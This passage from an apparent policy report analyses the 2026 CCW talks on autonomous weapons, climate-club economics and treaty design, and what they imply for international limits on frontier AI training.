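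US and Russian opposition watered down the outcome of the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supporters of a treaty may now have to choose between staying in that forum and leaving to negotiate something stronger, probably without either country.

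## What happened when AI came before consensus forums?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Geneva forum that some states had already bypassed to ban landmines and cluster munitions. They have mostly discussed civilian AI at looser meetings, where a government that dislikes a text can refuse to sign it but can't stop others from signing.

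The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework for separate protocols that each restrict one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties have adopted five protocols, the last in 2003, and each binds only the parties that choose to join it. Russia and the United States could therefore have let the others write a protocol on autonomous weapons and declined to join it, but they opposed even a decision to negotiate one.

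### Thirteen years of mandates

The parties held three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Every few years they have had to agree by consensus on what the experts should do next. The wording they agreed on in 2021 is in a report by the expert group (GGE on LAWS, 2022), and the 2023 wording is in the record of a later meeting of the parties (CCW, 2025).

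| Year | What the parties asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in autonomous weapons |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Over thirteen years, the experts' task has moved from questions to measures, then to parts of an instrument and finally to a whole instrument, but the parties have never told them to negotiate. The term "instrument" is deliberately vague. It can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and the 2023 mandate added that the group should not prejudge which.

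From 2024 the group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Its main safeguard is "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The text opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could accept a paragraph and still withdraw its agreement at the end.

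Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). By the end of the next session, in March 2026, the number had risen to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. But In den Bosch told reporters that month that governments would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty, and that consensus was difficult even on non-binding elements (Al-Monitor, 2026).

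The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after the United States and Russia had weakened it considerably. The number of states ready to negotiate had risen by more than half in a year, but under the consensus rule the increase gave them no more power over the text.

### How Russia blocked the agenda

The parties were due to choose the next mandate at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. They first had to adopt an agenda, which also required consensus.

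Russia had been using this requirement for years in a dispute over observers such as the Red Cross, campaign groups and the European Union. At the 2023 annual meeting, it argued that observers should speak only in informal sessions (Varella and Acheson, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, 2023). In 2024, it would not confirm the rules of procedure without limits on observers, so the parties held the whole meeting informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate.

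Russia's main target was the EU, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In the week before the review conference, two meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas. According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), Russia would let observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and the whole segment would stop if any party complained that an observer had broken this condition. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States, the other opponent of a treaty, also objected to the conditions, so Russia was not simply acting for both countries.

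Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference on its opening day, again over observers, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates were discussing the weapons mandate by Tuesday, but they had lost much of the first of five days. The consensus rule let Russia use one objection both to delay the talks and to press its complaint about the EU's speeches. The complaint was probably more than a pretext, because Russia had made similar demands at meetings where nobody was proposing a new treaty.

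### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a mandate for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, then offered a slower version with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the 2028 deadline. The United States instead proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

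The fullest account of what followed is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Brackets around every operative part, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
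| Friday night | A "protocol", and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The decisive meetings were closed, so some of the details rest on what delegates said in the corridors. NPR and the Associated Press report the same result.

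Before two in the morning, the supporters of a treaty had already made their biggest concession by dropping their demand that the result be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the others removed both. The head of the Russian delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Such a claim is nearly impossible to check in the middle of the night, and it works much like the advance commitments in Miettinen and Vanberg's model, because a negotiator who cannot give way leaves everyone else to make the concessions.

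Any of the treaty's supporters could have vetoed the final text. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had urged them to reject a mandate without a specified outcome, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources", but they accepted one. A day later in Antalya, the EU and its allies refused a weak climate pact. The consequences of having no deal probably explain much of the difference. The Paris Agreement would continue without the pact, but the expert group in Geneva had finished its three-year mandate, so a veto could have left governments with no talks on autonomous weapons at all.

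### What the new mandate allows

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service that links to the draft final document. One state can therefore block the text in the expert group. If the group agrees on a text, one state can still block its adoption as a protocol when the parties meet to decide.

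The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was positive too, but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The critics have the better case, because the parties had already told the experts to "elaborate" something in 2021, and five years later there were still no rules. This time, the experts must at least produce a complete instrument, which would give supporters a text to take elsewhere if the talks fail.

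### Why the two governments refused

Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier working paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The United States has said for years that it prefers voluntary standards to a treaty. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, it argued that autonomous functions could make weapons more accurate and so reduce harm to civilians. If that is right, a badly drafted ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But this argument concerns what a protocol should contain, and the United States could have made it during negotiations. It would still have had its veto, and it could have declined to join the final protocol.

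The two governments that blocked the talks may have wanted to prevent a standard that could limit their choices even if it did not bind them in law. Jurist reports that most governments at the conference thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, and a protocol would have turned that opinion into a standard for judging every country's weapons. The landmine treaty, for example, influenced American policy for years although the United States never joined. This motive is inferred from the two governments' conduct, since neither has given it as a reason.

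### The same question under majority voting

Three weeks before the conference, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. American policy had hardened since December 2023, when the United States voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4.

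The vote of 163 to 5 overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution referred to an "instrument", which need not be binding. During the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted far fewer supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Jurist describes these 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. If all 128 parties had voted and a two-thirds majority had been enough, supporters would have needed 86 votes, so they could have lost up to 12 of the 98 and still won.

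The resolution also asked the CCW to negotiate, although the General Assembly could have started negotiations itself by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. It had already taken a small step in that direction with a 2024 resolution that led to informal talks in New York the following May, open to states outside the CCW. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, wants Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Løvold also thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to look elsewhere.

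It is hard to say how much a treaty would achieve without Russia and the other main military powers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build. A treaty could therefore keep many countries from acquiring them, much as the landmine ban did with landmines. But the neighbours of Russia that recently left the landmine treaty may be reluctant to give up a new weapon that Russia keeps.

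### Civilian AI and the refusal to sign

At the international AI summits, each government chooses whether to sign a declaration. Its choice does not bind the others, so there is little to veto. About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government, by contrast, said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

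Under consensus, either government could have blocked the Paris declaration or made the others rewrite it. Neither had that power, so the declaration went ahead unchanged, but without the support of the country that had most of the leading AI companies. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed the next summit's declaration, which was voluntary and set no limits on AI development. Although no state has a veto at these summits, organisers have had to choose between an ambitious declaration and wide support, much as negotiators do under a consensus rule.

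The UN has used a vote to get past an objection. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The following February the United States objected to the appointment of the panel's 40 experts, and the Assembly appointed them anyway by 117 votes to 2. At the WTO, where appointments require consensus, American objections left the appeals tribunal with no members.

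The Assembly also gave the two bodies modest tasks. The panel summarises research and may not prescribe policies. The Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, ends with a summary by its co-chairs, so governments don't have to agree on every sentence. Neither body deals with military AI. This arrangement makes them difficult to block, but governments also have much less to fear from a panel that only reports on evidence than from one that could order inspections. The divided committee vote of November 2026 also showed that support for UN action on AI has limits.

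The United States and China have meanwhile dealt with each other directly. In November 2024, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up the AI incident channel and hold the dialogue. No third country could block either step. But the September agreement did little to change the American attitude to binding rules. Two months later in Geneva, US diplomats asked for five years of talks about non-binding rules.

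### How far the weapons talks are a guide to frontier AI

In one respect, the outlook for limits on AI training is better than the Geneva talks suggest. Russia did more than any other country to weaken the final mandate, but it is not among the leading developers of advanced AI. An agreement on the largest training runs would probably need only the United States, China and a few countries that make chips or host large data centres. Russia would have no veto if those governments negotiated among themselves, but taking the subject to a body like the CCW would give one to Russia and 127 other states, most of which have no large AI projects to limit.

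But removing Russia would still have left the United States, which had its own reasons for opposing binding rules in Geneva. The talks are less informative about China, which was not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October but may have had little need to object while two other powers were already doing so.

Governments may also see their interests differently when negotiating over AI training. Autonomous weapons mainly endanger the other side, and they could help Russia in the war it is fighting. A powerful AI system that its developers cannot control could harm the country that built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to accept limits, as long as its rivals accepted them too. Governments that regard the danger as remote will probably view limits on training much as Russia and the United States view limits on autonomous weapons.

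Compliance may also be easier to check. A drone can look the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets, and its owner may be able to switch between the two by changing the software. Large training runs are harder to disguise because of the chips and electricity they need. The experts in Geneva have spent most of their time on definitions and the meaning of human control, so their work offers little guidance on how to inspect a data centre.

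The pace of the talks would be a serious problem for any AI agreement, because a compute threshold could be out of date before the text was finished. Schialer's plan, which Russia and the United States considered too ambitious, provided for only 30 days of negotiations over two years.

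## Can a club of willing states go first, and who must be in it?

Governments that cannot persuade everyone can start with the states that are willing, as 67 WTO members did with their e-commerce agreement and Canada and its partners did with landmines. States outside such a club cannot veto what it does, but they often benefit without doing their share, so every government has a reason to let others go first. Economists have studied this problem mostly for climate change, using models that give fairly precise estimates of how large a club can grow.

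### Why clubs stay small

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) models identical states that can each act on a shared problem or do nothing. If *z* states act, a state that acts gets *dz* − *c* and a state that does nothing gets *bz*. Here *c* is the cost of acting, and each state's action is worth *d* to every state that acts and *b* to every state that doesn't.

Suppose there are 100 states, and each state that acts loses 3.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state would act alone, because it would lose 3.5 for a benefit of 1. If all 100 acted, each would have a net gain of 96.5.

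States can also sign a treaty and decide together whether to act. Three members would each lose 0.5 by acting, so a treaty with three members does nothing. Four members would each gain 0.5, so they act. The treaty then stops growing:

| Who is deciding | Payoff now | Payoff after switching |
|---|---|---|
| A member thinking of leaving | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 | 0, because the other three would stop acting |
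| An outsider thinking of joining | 4 | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 |

Economists call a treaty internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. This treaty meets both conditions. Each outsider gets eight times as much as each member, and the world gains 386, which is 4% of the 9,650 it would gain if everyone acted.

A treaty with more than four members would not last. If 50 states had joined and one left, the other 49 would continue to act because they would still gain 45.5 each, and the gain of the state that left would rise from 46.5 to 49. The members could threaten to stop acting if anyone left, but nobody would believe them, because stopping would hurt them too much. Barrett finds the same limit of four when states interact repeatedly and can punish one another, provided they can also renegotiate a punishment that harms them all.

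In general, the stable treaty has the smallest whole number of members above *c*/*d*. If acting cost 99.5 instead of 3.5, all 100 states would join instead of four, because each would know that the treaty would collapse without it. But each would gain only 0.5, or 50 in total. Barrett concludes that treaties can sustain worldwide cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

Later models mostly give similar results. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews them and cites a 2006 result that, under common assumptions about costs and benefits, no more than four countries will join, however many there are. Models with unequal countries can produce large coalitions, but in one of them the coalition is large only because it includes countries that contribute little. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial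 Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) gives a more hopeful result. In its model, where members cooperate only partially, a small coalition can grow large over time. The paper also finds a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lasting and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

### What a penalty changes

Suppose that members can impose a penalty *p* on outsiders. If *m* states are acting, an outsider gets *m* − *p*. If it joins, it gives up 3.5 and adds 1 to the total, so it gets *m* − 2.5. Joining is therefore worthwhile once the penalty reaches 2.5, whatever the size of the club. At that level every state would join, so no penalty would be imposed.

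*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) applied this idea to carbon emissions. Each member of the proposed club would keep its domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions at four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%.

| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Tariff on outsiders | Result |
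|---|---|---|
| Any | None | No region joins |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | Full participation |
| $50 | 5% or more | At least 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | Up to 10% | Never full participation, and little benefit below the highest tariffs |

One of the worked examples shows how a tariff can change a government's decision. With a $25 carbon price, no tariff and the other rich countries already inside, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off joining. Much of that gain is income from the tariffs the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, and this income would shrink as they joined. Without it, the United States would still be $7.4 billion better off joining, on the same figures.

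The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because members must raise their own prices by more than they would at $25, while the tariff on non-members stays the same. A large country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would choose a carbon price of $2.50 if the efficient price were $25, and $10 if it were $100. To join, it would have to raise its price by $22.50 in the first case and $90 in the second. Nordhaus also simulated a club of the countries that had Kyoto targets, with no penalty for leaving, and it collapsed every time.

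These results depend on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus supposes that governments would first amend trade law to forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, think a promise not to retaliate would not be credible, because fear of retaliation is what keeps tariffs low. In their model, if outsiders can retaliate, a club either fails completely or has a tipping point in membership, below which members want to leave and above which outsiders want to join.

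In the 100-state example, that point comes at 50 members if each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.05. The penalty for staying out is then 2.5, and all the other states join. If each outsider also imposes tariffs that cost each member 0.05, a state will join only if at least 75 others are in, so a club that started with 60 members would lose them all.

Drafters can set the entry-into-force threshold just above the tipping point, where enough states have ratified to make joining worthwhile for the rest. Until then, nobody has to act or start a trade war. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with volunteers. Groups tried to link trade to cooperation more often when any one player could impose the link on the whole group. They coordinated more successfully, and earned more overall, when the link needed enough votes to pass the tipping point. Such a threshold specifies a number of states rather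 than naming them, so it avoids the vetoes that the nuclear test ban treaty gave to its 44 listed states.

### What happened when governments tried it

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best evidence that a penalty on non-members can work. From 1 January 1990, Article 4 required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members. Members could not sell the chemicals to non-members either, and the ban later covered products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The protocol could take effect with only eleven ratifications, as long as those states accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals.

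Almost every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. India resisted at first but joined in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and richer countries promised payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Wagner (2016) used ratification dates to estimate how countries influenced each other, and Barrett and Dannenberg read the results as showing that early members drew others in because of the trade ban.

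Barrett says in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that members never had to carry out their threat to ban trade with outsiders. Outsiders believed the threat because a ban also served the members' own interests, by stopping factories from moving abroad and selling back to them. Alongside this threat, rich countries had by July 2007 paid $2.27 billion into a fund that covered developing countries' costs of complying.

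But the ozone problem was unusually easy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists its advantages, including a clear danger of skin cancer, scientific agreement and reasonable substitutes for the chemicals. Barrett adds that the benefits were so large compared with the costs that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The trade restrictions and the fund therefore had to win over poorer countries. The protocol doesn't show that a trade ban can make a great power give up something it badly wants.

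The European Union's carbon border charge is a more recent test. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other goods have owed roughly what an EU producer would pay for the carbon emitted in making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge applies to these goods wherever they come from, and a country can reduce it without joining an agreement.

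The main purpose of the EU's carbon border charge is to stop EU producers from losing business to dirtier competitors. *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma*, which discusses the charge as a de facto climate club, points out that EU institutions have repeatedly said they also want to prompt other countries to adopt equally strict policies. There are signs that this works on some neighbours and trading partners. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. Charging for carbon at home lets a government keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey had other reasons too, so it is hard to say how much the border charge contributed.

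Larger countries have resisted the charge. India and China say it shifts the cost of climate policy onto poorer countries. Russia filed a WTO complaint in May 2025. That August, the United States got the EU to promise more flexibility for American exporters as part of a wider trade deal. So the charge seems to have the most influence on middle-sized countries that depend on the EU market, and the least on the biggest emitters.

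### When one outsider can cause the harm

A climate club that covers half the world's emissions solves roughly half the problem, because every cut helps a little. But if the danger from AI comes from a single system that its developer cannot control, the riskiest state outside the club matters much more than the average one.

Suppose ten states could train such a system, and each one outside an agreement has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. With all ten outside, the chance of a catastrophe is 65%. With two outside it is 19%, with one it is 10%, and with none it is zero if the members comply. The other 180 or so countries do not affect this risk as long as they remain unable to train such a system.

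On these numbers, a partial club is well worth having, assuming that outsiders behave the same way whatever the members do. But if the members slow down, an outsider might feel less pressure and take more care, or it might speed up because it can now win. A government that expects the outsider to speed up will see little point in a partial club, and may think it makes things worse by giving the lead to the less careful side.

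Nordhaus's simulations did not include a catastrophic threshold, a level of emissions beyond which damage becomes unlimited. Nordhaus expected such a threshold to raise "a different set of issues" for anyone designing a club.

An AI agreement that depended on two governments could, in one respect, be easier to hold together than a climate treaty that depends on dozens. States free-ride in Barrett's model because a large club continues without them. If only two states matter, neither can leave and still benefit from the other's restraint, and the model always allows a stable agreement between two.

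That result assumes that the states deal with each other repeatedly and that a state that cheats gains only briefly before the other responds. A government that secretly trained a far more powerful AI system might gain a lead so large that its rival could no longer respond effectively. If a government thinks that advanced AI is safe and will decide the balance of power, the penalty for staying out of the club would have to outweigh the power it expects to gain. A tariff of 5% or 10% would be far too small, as it was with a carbon price of $100.

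### Which states are indispensable for AI?

A state can be indispensable because its companies could train a dangerous model, or because others need something it makes in order to train one. Around 2025 the list was short:

| Place | What it controls | What its absence would allow |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading developers and chip designers, and about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters that the research group Epoch AI tracked | The most capable developers carry on without limits |
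| China | About 15% of that computing power, and many of the best open-weight models | Developers a few months behind the frontier carry on |
| Taiwan | Production of nearly all the most advanced AI chips, at TSMC | Outsiders buy chips |
| Netherlands | The only commercial machines for printing the most advanced chips, made by ASML | Outsiders equip their own chip factories |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need, made by SK Hynix and Samsung | Outsiders get a part they struggle to make themselves |
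| Japan | Essential chipmaking equipment and materials | Outsiders replace supplies that members withhold |

Epoch's data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, so the shares are rough. They also show which countries host the chips, and the users may be based elsewhere. American companies, for example, are building large data centres in the Gulf, so an agreement would need either the host governments or the US government to allow inspections there.

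Including Taiwan is legally difficult because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China objects when it takes part in international bodies as one. The WTO avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory. An AI agreement could use a similar arrangement, or it could leave Taiwan out and rely on American export rules, which already restrict what TSMC can sell.

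The number of states that must join also depends on the compute threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that thresholds proposed for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip, running at a realistic 40% of its top speed, would take about a month to perform 10²¹ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ in the same time would take about 10,000 of them. Almost any government or university could exceed the lower threshold, so the club would need nearly every state as a member, or very tight control of chips. Only a few countries have clusters big enough to exceed the higher threshold quickly.

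### How long would a small club be enough?

A small club works only until outsiders catch up, which they can do by buying or making more chips, finding better algorithms, or downloading a model that someone else has trained.

Better algorithms alone would reduce a club's lead fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that improvements halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of the computing power it needs for a dangerous model would have enough in about 27 months, without acquiring more chips. The estimate is uncertain, and progress might slow if the leading companies stopped publishing or releasing anything that others could copy.

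Chip controls can keep outsiders short of hardware for longer, but probably not forever. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells, and that the government hoped to make working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the fastest route. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best of them were about a year behind the best closed models. A year later, using a different measure, it put the gap at about three months. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

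If the United States and its allies agreed to stop at their current level and China kept up its pace, Chinese developers would match that level in well under a year and then pull ahead. A Western club could slow them by cutting off chips and keeping its own methods secret, which might stretch the period to a couple of years. That could be enough time to finish some safety research or to negotiate with China, but it would not make the limit durable.

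A club that included both countries would last longer. Developers elsewhere are further behind, have fewer chips, and depend on suppliers that the two governments could pressure heavily. But members would have to stop their own companies from releasing the weights of models near the limit, because those releases would bring every other country closer to it.

Chatham House doubts that either the United States or China would join. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through an international agreement, since it can regulate at home. It also argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. China's objection might be easier to meet, because inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without seeing a model. The American objection would weaken if the government came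 to fear a foreign AI system that it could not control through domestic regulation.

### The clubs that already exist

Several groups of states already cooperate on AI, but none limits what anyone may build. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty, called the Framework Convention, requires governments to make sure AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. China took no part in the negotiations.

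The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, but it was still not in force at the end of 2025. Five very small countries could bring it into force without any state that trains advanced models. The low threshold suits a human rights treaty, which, like the landmine ban, can do some good without the major powers.

The convention would do little about dangerous training runs. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also generally exempts research and development on systems not yet in use. Governments would probably claim at least one of these exemptions for the most worrying AI projects. The negotiators chose wide membership over strict rules, and the exemptions helped to bring in states such as the United States and the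 United Kingdom.

Joining is harder for countries that did not help to write the convention. Once it is in force, the Council of Europe can invite them only if all the existing parties agree. Each party therefore has a veto over new members, and any one of them could keep China out even if China wanted to join.

The international network of AI safety institutes is closer to the technical work that an AI limit would need. Its members test models together and compare methods. Government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation".

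Scholefield and colleagues want to turn the network into a regulator. Under their proposed treaty, the institutes would oversee audits of every model above a compute threshold and could pause a model's development if they found the risk unacceptable. This would be a major change, because the institutes have mostly relied on companies to give them access, and the British one has said that its tests cannot certify that a model is safe. China is not in the network, so a pause ordered by the network would not stop Chinese developers.

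Pax Silica, the group with the strongest hold on the supply chain, currently works to build AI faster and to depend less on China. The United States launched it in December 2025, with early members that included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Chatham House describes it as a "coalition of capabilities", held together more by supply-chain security and economic advantage than by shared values. Its members could in principle refuse chips to anyone who broke a limit on AI training, but a government that joined to build AI faster may not want to use them that way.

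### The states left outside

A club that sets rules for other countries provokes resentment. Barrett (2008) asks who has the right to decide what another country ought to do, and how severely to punish it for refusing. He gives the example of a climate change debate that Britain held in the UN Security Council. Many countries without a seat there were angry that the Council was discussing the subject, even though the debate ended without a resolution. A few rich countries that set limits on AI for everyone would meet the same reaction, especially if their own companies already had powerful models and the limits kept other countries from developing equally powerful ones. India has made the same complaint about nuclear weapons rules for decades.

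States angry at being left out can also form their own clubs. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects many overlapping institutions to govern AI, some open to all and others selective. It says small groups can move faster, but warns that dissatisfied states may seek a friendlier forum or create a rival one. It therefore approves of Britain's decision to invite China to the first AI summit in 2023. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. If that organization adopted competing rules, countries could choose the less demanding set.

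A penalty on outsiders also has to end when they join. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that accepted the limits could trade freely with the other members. But the United States has never offered to lift its chip controls if China limits its AI training. To Beijing, the controls look like an attempt to keep China behind, which encourages it to build its own chips and gives it no reason to accept a limit. China can also retaliate, as it did in October 2025, when it answered an expansion of American export controls with sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, both governments had suspended the new measures.

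Supporters of clubs have partial answers. The simplest is open accession, which lets any state that accepts the obligations join without the existing members' permission. This removes the complaint that the club is closed, though a country that had no part in writing the rules may still resent them. But if new members get a veto over later decisions, a state could join in order to block them.

Sharing the benefits would probably win over more governments. Chatham House finds that many countries without leading AI companies care more about access to AI than about regulating it, and that fear of losing access has made them less willing to support strict rules. A club that controlled the best chips and models could attract these countries by offering them access. But sharing can also spread the danger. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for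 peaceful purposes. An AI club could reduce this risk by letting new members use models over the internet without giving them the weights or large numbers of chips. It could then cut off a member that broke the rules.

Under staged entry, some members take on weaker obligations than others. Iverson (2024) extended Nordhaus's climate club with a second tier of countries, which would have to charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. First-tier countries then have more reason to raise their carbon prices, because second-tier prices rise with them. In the simulations, the stable first tier consisted of just the United States and the EU. Together, the two tiers cut emissions four and a half times as much as countries acting separately would, but only a third as much as would be efficient.

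An AI agreement could begin in a similar way, with strict limits for the leading developers and only chip records and inspections for everyone else. This would suit countries that are years away from training a dangerous model, but not China. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its first limits, and an AI developer only months behind the frontier could, in a small part of that time, do all the damage the agreement was meant to prevent. China would need to accept the main limits from the start, and it is unlikely to accept them in a treaty that other governments have already written.

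## Do opt-outs and withdrawal rights save agreements or hollow them out?

Members of an agreement usually need to change its rules after they join. Some drafters let a majority decide, so that no single state can veto a change, and give outvoted states some protection, ranging from a right to ignore one rule to a right to leave the agreement.

| Rules | How members adopt a change | What an outvoted state can do |
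|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol limits on listed chemicals | Two-thirds vote, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | Comply or leave |
| Shipping pollution rules | Two-thirds vote, after which silence counts as acceptance | Decline the change and stay |
| Whaling limits | Three-quarters vote | Object within a deadline and stay |
| International Health Regulations | Majority vote | Reject the change within a deadline and stay |

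### A vote that binds everyone

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) gives an outvoted state the least protection. Its parties can tighten the limits on a chemical it already lists without anyone ratifying the change, which is called an adjustment. Under the current text, they must see a proposal six months ahead and make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a vote of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after the UN officially notifies them.

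If 150 developing and 50 developed countries voted, an adjustment would need 134 votes, including at least 76 from developing countries and 26 from developed ones. No state could block it alone, but 25 developed countries together could. The original rule protected large users of the chemicals by requiring that the countries in the two-thirds majority account for at least half of total consumption. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, an arrangement much like the compromise that the United States and some EU countries refused in the climate talks.

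Parties agreed adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, apparently without a vote. The possibility of a vote may still have discouraged holdouts. The 1987 text would only have halved developed countries' consumption of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, those countries had to phase them out by 1996, except for a few essential uses. In 2007 the parties brought forward developing countries' deadline for HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs, and the change took effect the next year. The Kyoto Protocol's second round of targets, which needed ratification, took effect eight years after it was agreed.

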